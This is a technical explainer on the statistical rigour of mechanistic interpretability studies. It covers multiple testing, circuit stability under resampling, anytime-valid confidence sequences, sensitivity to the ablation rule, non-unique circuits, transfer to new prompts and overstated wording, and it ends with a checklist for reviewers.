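Repeating an intervention on the same network and prompt gives the same output, so the operator can measure its effect on that prompt exactly. But the operator wants to know the average effect on all prompts of that kind, and tests only a sample of them. A component with no average effect can appear to have one in the sample by chance.

A test at the 5% level lets a component that doesn't matter pass one time in twenty. If the operator tests all 1,056 components of the hypothetical 32-layer model and none of them matters, about 53 will pass. If 20 matter and the test finds them all, about 72 will pass, including 52 that don't matter. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues showed the same problem in brain imaging when they scanned a dead salmon and, without correcting for the number of tests, found apparent brain activity.

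The two common corrections both use the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the component has no effect.

- The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. A component passes only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 1,056, or about 0.00005. The chance of even one false positive is then at most 5%.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 1,056. The first k components pass. On average, at most 5% of the components that pass are false, provided the tests are independent or positively related.

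The second correction suits a list of candidates for further study, and the first suits a claim about one particular head.

Neither correction makes the measured effects accurate. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and no component matters, the largest of 1,056 estimates will typically be about 0.3. A component picked for having the largest effect will therefore usually look weaker when measured again. The operator should remeasure it on prompts that weren't used to choose it, preferably with new wording, because prompts from the same template can share an accidental feature.

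With enough prompts, nearly every component will pass a test for a nonzero effect, because hardly any component has an effect of exactly zero. Comparing the effect with those of matched random controls is more informative. If a component's effect is larger than those of all N random controls, its p-value is 1 / (N + 1), so passing the Bonferroni threshold for 1,056 components takes at least 21,119 controls for each one. Choosing ten candidates on one set of prompts and testing only those on another takes much less compute. The threshold is then 0.005, which can be reached with 199 controls per candidate. A finding fails if its effect shrinks to almost nothing on the held-out prompts, or if random controls often have effects at least as large.

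### Stability under new data and settings

A circuit can be unstable even if its average effects are not due to chance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

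An average score can be reliable even when scores vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But finding a circuit means deciding whether to keep each of many edges, and a small change in an edge's score can push it across the cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used the prompts about Mary and John, subject-verb agreement, and sentences to be completed with a later year than the one given. To see how much a circuit depends on its sample, they repeated each search on 100 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

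| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Edges shared by two circuits of 100 edges | How often the circuit's answer differed from the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of the same prompts | 0.56 | 72 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 88 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 89 | 15% |

New datasets changed the circuits less than bootstrap samples did, which is odd because the two should change them about equally if the samples are equally large. The datasets may have differed in size. The figure for paraphrases leaves out subject-verb agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

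Settings mattered even more. On the task with years, one version of EAP-IG gave a circuit of 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Another version, which took the median of each edge's scores instead of their sum and replaced the activations differently, gave one of ten edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, yet their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts.

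However, many of these circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On the prompts about Mary and John, the circuits in the same model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. We can learn little from their instability about whether faithful circuits are stable. Repeating the experiment with circuits large enough to be faithful would be more informative.

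Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if at least 100 bootstrap searches give an average Jaccard index above 0.8. An operator who plans to steer at three heads needs to know the share of searches in which those three heads appear, because the rest of the circuit can vary without affecting the plan. If one of the heads appears in only half the searches, its selection depends too much on the sample.

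### Error bounds that allow for looking

An ordinary confidence interval is valid if the analyst fixes the number of interventions in advance. In practice, people check the results after 100 interventions, continue if the answer is unclear, and stop when the results look good. Running an ordinary test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm.

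Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a statistical tool for this problem, the confidence sequence. It gives an interval Cₙ after every test n, with the guarantee

P(θ ∈ Cₙ for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the true average and δ is the permitted error rate. Because all the intervals are valid together, the analyst can look at any time and stop for any reason. The procedure has five steps.

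1. Fix the quantity θ before starting. This means choosing a distribution of prompts, a distribution Π of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, such as the recovery from activation patching.
2. Draw a prompt and an intervention, run the network and record the score.
3. Update the interval. In the simplest version, it is the average score plus or minus √(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²). The δₙ for all n add up to δ, so the chance of an error at any look is at most δ.
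4. If some interventions seem to fail more often, sample them more often. The sampling distribution becomes q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃, where q̃ favours the suspected failures and α is the share of the mixture it gets. To keep the average on target, multiply each score by Π/q, which means that an intervention sampled twice as often as planned counts half as much. The interval in step 3 also has to be wider by a factor of 1/(1 − α).
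5. Stop when the whole interval lies above the required value or the budget runs out.

With 2,000 tests and δ = 5%, the simple interval extends 0.070 on either side of the average, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval that permits only one look. Asiaee also uses a tighter version based on betting. To test a possible average m, such as 0.9, the analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that scores will be higher than m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ = 20 units is at most 5%. An analyst who reaches 20 units can therefore rule out m. For m = 0.9, if every score is 1 and the analyst stakes half the money on each test, each test multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05, and the total passes 20 units after 62 tests.

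Asiaee tried both versions on sets of heads from the circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the behaviour on average. The betting version needed 102 tests to certify a recovery of at least 90%, while the simple version needed 1,875. To check the guarantee, Asiaee ran 500 trials on a small image classifier, looking at the interval after every ten tests and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The betting version's 95% intervals contained the true average in 96.6% of trials.

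The guarantee covers decisions about when to stop and which interventions to sample next, but not a change in what is measured. An operator who sees a disappointing result and switches to another head, set of prompts or score is measuring a new quantity, which needs its own share of the error rate. For K candidates, each interval has to use δ/K. An operator who plans for this loses little precision, because even with 1,056 candidates the simple interval after 2,000 tests widens only from 0.070 to 0.081.

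Sampling suspected failures more often took more tests than ordinary random sampling. To show that a poor simplification of the classifier scored below 0.7, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests, and sampling guided by earlier failures needed 118. To certify a borderline simplification, the figures were 1,217 and 3,800. The method is still valuable because it makes it safe to look for failures.

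The certified number can also be misleading if the score behind it is flawed. Asiaee's recovery score cannot fall below 0, so a prompt on which the patch makes the answer worse counts the same as one on which it does nothing. A reviewer should ask for the share of prompts that the patch makes worse. Asiaee also stresses that the method doesn't determine whether the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest. For example, restoring only three late heads recovered 96.4% of the behaviour, but heads near the output can pass such a test without doing most of the computation.

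### Testing the explanation

Two older methods test the explanation more directly. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed statistical tests for three properties a circuit should have: it should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in it, and it should contain nothing unnecessary. Of the six published circuits they tested, the synthetic ones, which researchers had built into a model by hand, had these properties, while those discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees.

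These three tests evaluate a given circuit. They don't show whether another sample of prompts would have led to the same circuit, so a circuit could pass all three and still be unstable.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether the details a hypothesis leaves out are irrelevant. Suppose the operator believes that a head's output carries the colour of Box A and nothing else that matters. If so, the head's output on the usual box prompt should be interchangeable with its output on "Box A is blue. Box B is yellow. Box B's color is", because Box A is blue in both. The experimenter makes such a swap for every part of the network that the hypothesis describes, and replaces the activations of the supposedly irrelevant parts with their activations on random prompts. If the model's performance drops, the hypothesis is missing something that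 matters. In this example, performance would drop if the head's output also carried information on which box the question is about.

A hypothesis can pass an activation-swapping test because it treats few details of the prompt as irrelevant. If it treats none as irrelevant, the experimenter can only swap activations between identical prompts, which changes nothing. A pass is therefore more impressive for a simple hypothesis. The result is an average over random swaps, so an analyst can compute a confidence sequence for it.

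### Dependence on the ablation rule

Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method had a large effect on the scores. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation method.

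A circuit that leaves out a component with a constant output could pass a test that uses mean ablation, which keeps that output, but fail one that uses zero ablation, which removes it. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation rule can even reverse the ranking of two methods for finding circuits.

A circuit's score also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Some researchers keep all the edges that leave a head if the circuit contains any one of them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A reviewer who sees a small circuit with an excellent score should ask which of the two tests produced it.

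Researchers have standardised parts of this process since 2024. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixes the tasks, corrupted prompts and circuit sizes, and InterpBench provides small models with known circuits. CircuitKIT, the library from Seth and colleagues, stores scores from different search methods in one format, along with the search settings. It reports six diagnostics instead of a single score and includes matched baselines. Its developers' employer publishes it, and the field hasn't agreed on it as a standard. Scores from different papers are still comparable only if the papers use the same ablation rule, prompts and treatment of edges.

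Until such a standard exists, the operator should report the score under at least two rules, including one that resembles the planned intervention. For example, someone who plans to switch off a head by setting it to zero needs to know what zero ablation does. If the conclusion holds under only one rule, the operator should limit the claim to that rule.

### When several circuits pass the same tests

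Even a faithful circuit may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer every time when run alone. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

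Méloux and colleagues also started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found matches with perfect interchange accuracy for both algorithms, 159 in total.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a harmless extra connection, so they are not necessarily rival explanations. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss because they describe different computations. The median number of explanations, counted as combinations of circuit and reading, rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, with no clear further drop beyond four tasks. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so these results don't show how many explanations a language model would allow. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone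 who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

Whether the differences matter depends on how the circuit will be used. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They tested five sets of tokens, four grouped by frequency from rare to common and one mixed. For each set, they used ACDC to find three circuits in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

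The models seem to copy rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, even though the circuits found for them had different edges and those for rare tokens were larger. Edges found for only one frequency band also helped with the others, and activations were interchangeable between bands. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that did the same thing.

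The tests could have missed a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the transfer test could reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The tests also didn't cover individual token positions or features inside components.

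When two circuits seem to reflect separate mechanisms, these results suggest running each circuit on the other's prompts. If both still work, the difference in their edges isn't evidence for separate mechanisms. If both fail, a single steering vector may not cover both sets of prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues advise keeping the edges that appear in most searches. This is a good way to find a stable place to intervene when steering, but it can mislead someone who wants to disable a behaviour. If either of two heads can supply the colour of Box A, ACDC might keep each one in half of the searches, and this rule could then drop both. The edges that appear only occasionally are therefore worth testing as possible backup routes.

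### Transfer to new prompts

If only the prompts change, the network's weights stay the same, and so does the effect of an intervention on any given prompt. The average effect changes because the mix of prompts changes. Let e(z) be the average effect on prompts of type z, and P*(z) the share of that type in use. The average effect in use is then

Σ e(z) · P*(z).

Suppose a steering vector raises the refusal rate on harmful requests by 40 percentage points in English and 10 points in German. If 90% of the test prompts are in English and the rest are in German, the measured effect is 37 points. If requests in use are split evenly between the two languages, the effect will be 25 points. The operator can calculate this without new tests if the tests include every type of prompt in use and, within each type, the prompts in use don't differ from the tested ones in a way that changes the effect.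 If the German requests in use come at the end of long conversations and the tested ones didn't, the 10-point figure may be wrong.

Knowing the causal route helps us decide which differences matter. If a push works by changing the colour that a head copies from the word after "Box A is", it should still work with other colours or with a third box. It may fail if the prompt describes the colours in a table, because the model may then use another head. Further training can change e(z) itself, and then reweighting old results no longer works.

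Bareinboim and Pearl developed transportability, a general theory of when causal effects carry over from one population to another. Joshi and colleagues propose applying it to networks, but whether it can predict which prompts an edit will work on is still an open question. Joshi and colleagues cite several failures the theory would have to explain, including steering vectors with the wrong strength for new kinds of data and edited facts that revert when someone paraphrases the question. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which found that the circuit for Mary and John can fail on harmless inputs.

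Some findings also hold on new inputs. The copying circuits worked on both rare and common tokens, and in Steele and colleagues' experiments, subspaces trained on one kind of context also controlled answers about others. But in both cases the task stayed the same and only the words or the setting changed, which is a much smaller shift than the one from an operator's test set to what the public will type into a chatbot.

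To check for transfer, the operator should leave whole types of prompt out of the training set, such as a language, a topic or a prompt format, and report the effect on each one. A random split into training and test prompts doesn't check for transfer, because both halves contain the same types. The effect should be reported separately for each type because a vector that works well on average can still do nothing, or push the wrong way, on some types. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for a concept varies greatly with context, so such cases are likely for any fixed vector.

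### Wording

A sound experiment can still mislead if its author overstates the result. Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For each claim, they compared the level of evidence the method could provide (association, intervention or counterfactual) with the level the wording suggested. They classed verbs such as "correlates with" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "computes" as counterfactual, the highest level. They also put the definite article, as in "the circuit", at the highest level because it suggests that there is only one.

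The wording was stronger than the method supported in 53.5% of the claims (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). Most of these claims were one level too strong, typically because authors used activation patching and then wrote that a component "performs" a task. In 12.4% of all claims, the wording was two levels too strong, as when authors described a probe's success as "the model encodes X". Overstatement was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

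The audit has several weaknesses.

- A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original classifications under human oversight. When Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims to seven models with a fixed prompt, the share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 42%.
- Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that they had set in advance.
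- The coding rules ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". If one doesn't count gaps that rest only on conventional words or a definite article, the share falls to 47%.
- The rules for the audit treat "encodes" as a claim at the highest level, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats it as a claim about association. They also place interchange interventions at different levels in the two documents.
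- They didn't choose the papers at random or publish the list, so the share may not hold for the whole field.

The contradiction over "encodes" inadvertently supports the audit's main point, since even people who study this problem use the word inconsistently. But it also means the figure depends on a disputed definition. Joshi and colleagues present the audit as a measure of how readers could misunderstand claims, not as evidence that the findings are wrong.

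An operator can avoid the problem by describing the experiment, as in this invented result: "Replacing the output of head 14.3 changed the named colour on 82% of 500 held-out prompts, compared with 6% for random heads." This gives readers the intervention, the effect, the prompts and the comparison, while "Head 14.3 encodes the colour" leaves them to guess what the experiment was.

### A checklist for reviewers

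These questions combine the checks above with items from the reporting checklists by Joshi and colleagues and by Asiaee.

1. What exactly did the operator change, on which prompts, and how did they score the output?
2. How many components, directions and settings did they try, and did they correct for that number?
3. Does the effect hold on held-out prompts and exceed that of repeated random controls?
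4. How often does the component or edge appear when they repeat the search on resampled prompts?
5. If they looked at results before stopping, do the error bounds allow for it?
6. Does the conclusion hold under a second ablation rule?
7. Which other circuits or directions pass the same tests, and do they work on each other's prompts?
8. What is the effect on each type of prompt, including types left out of the search?
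9. Does the wording go beyond the intervention and the prompts tested?
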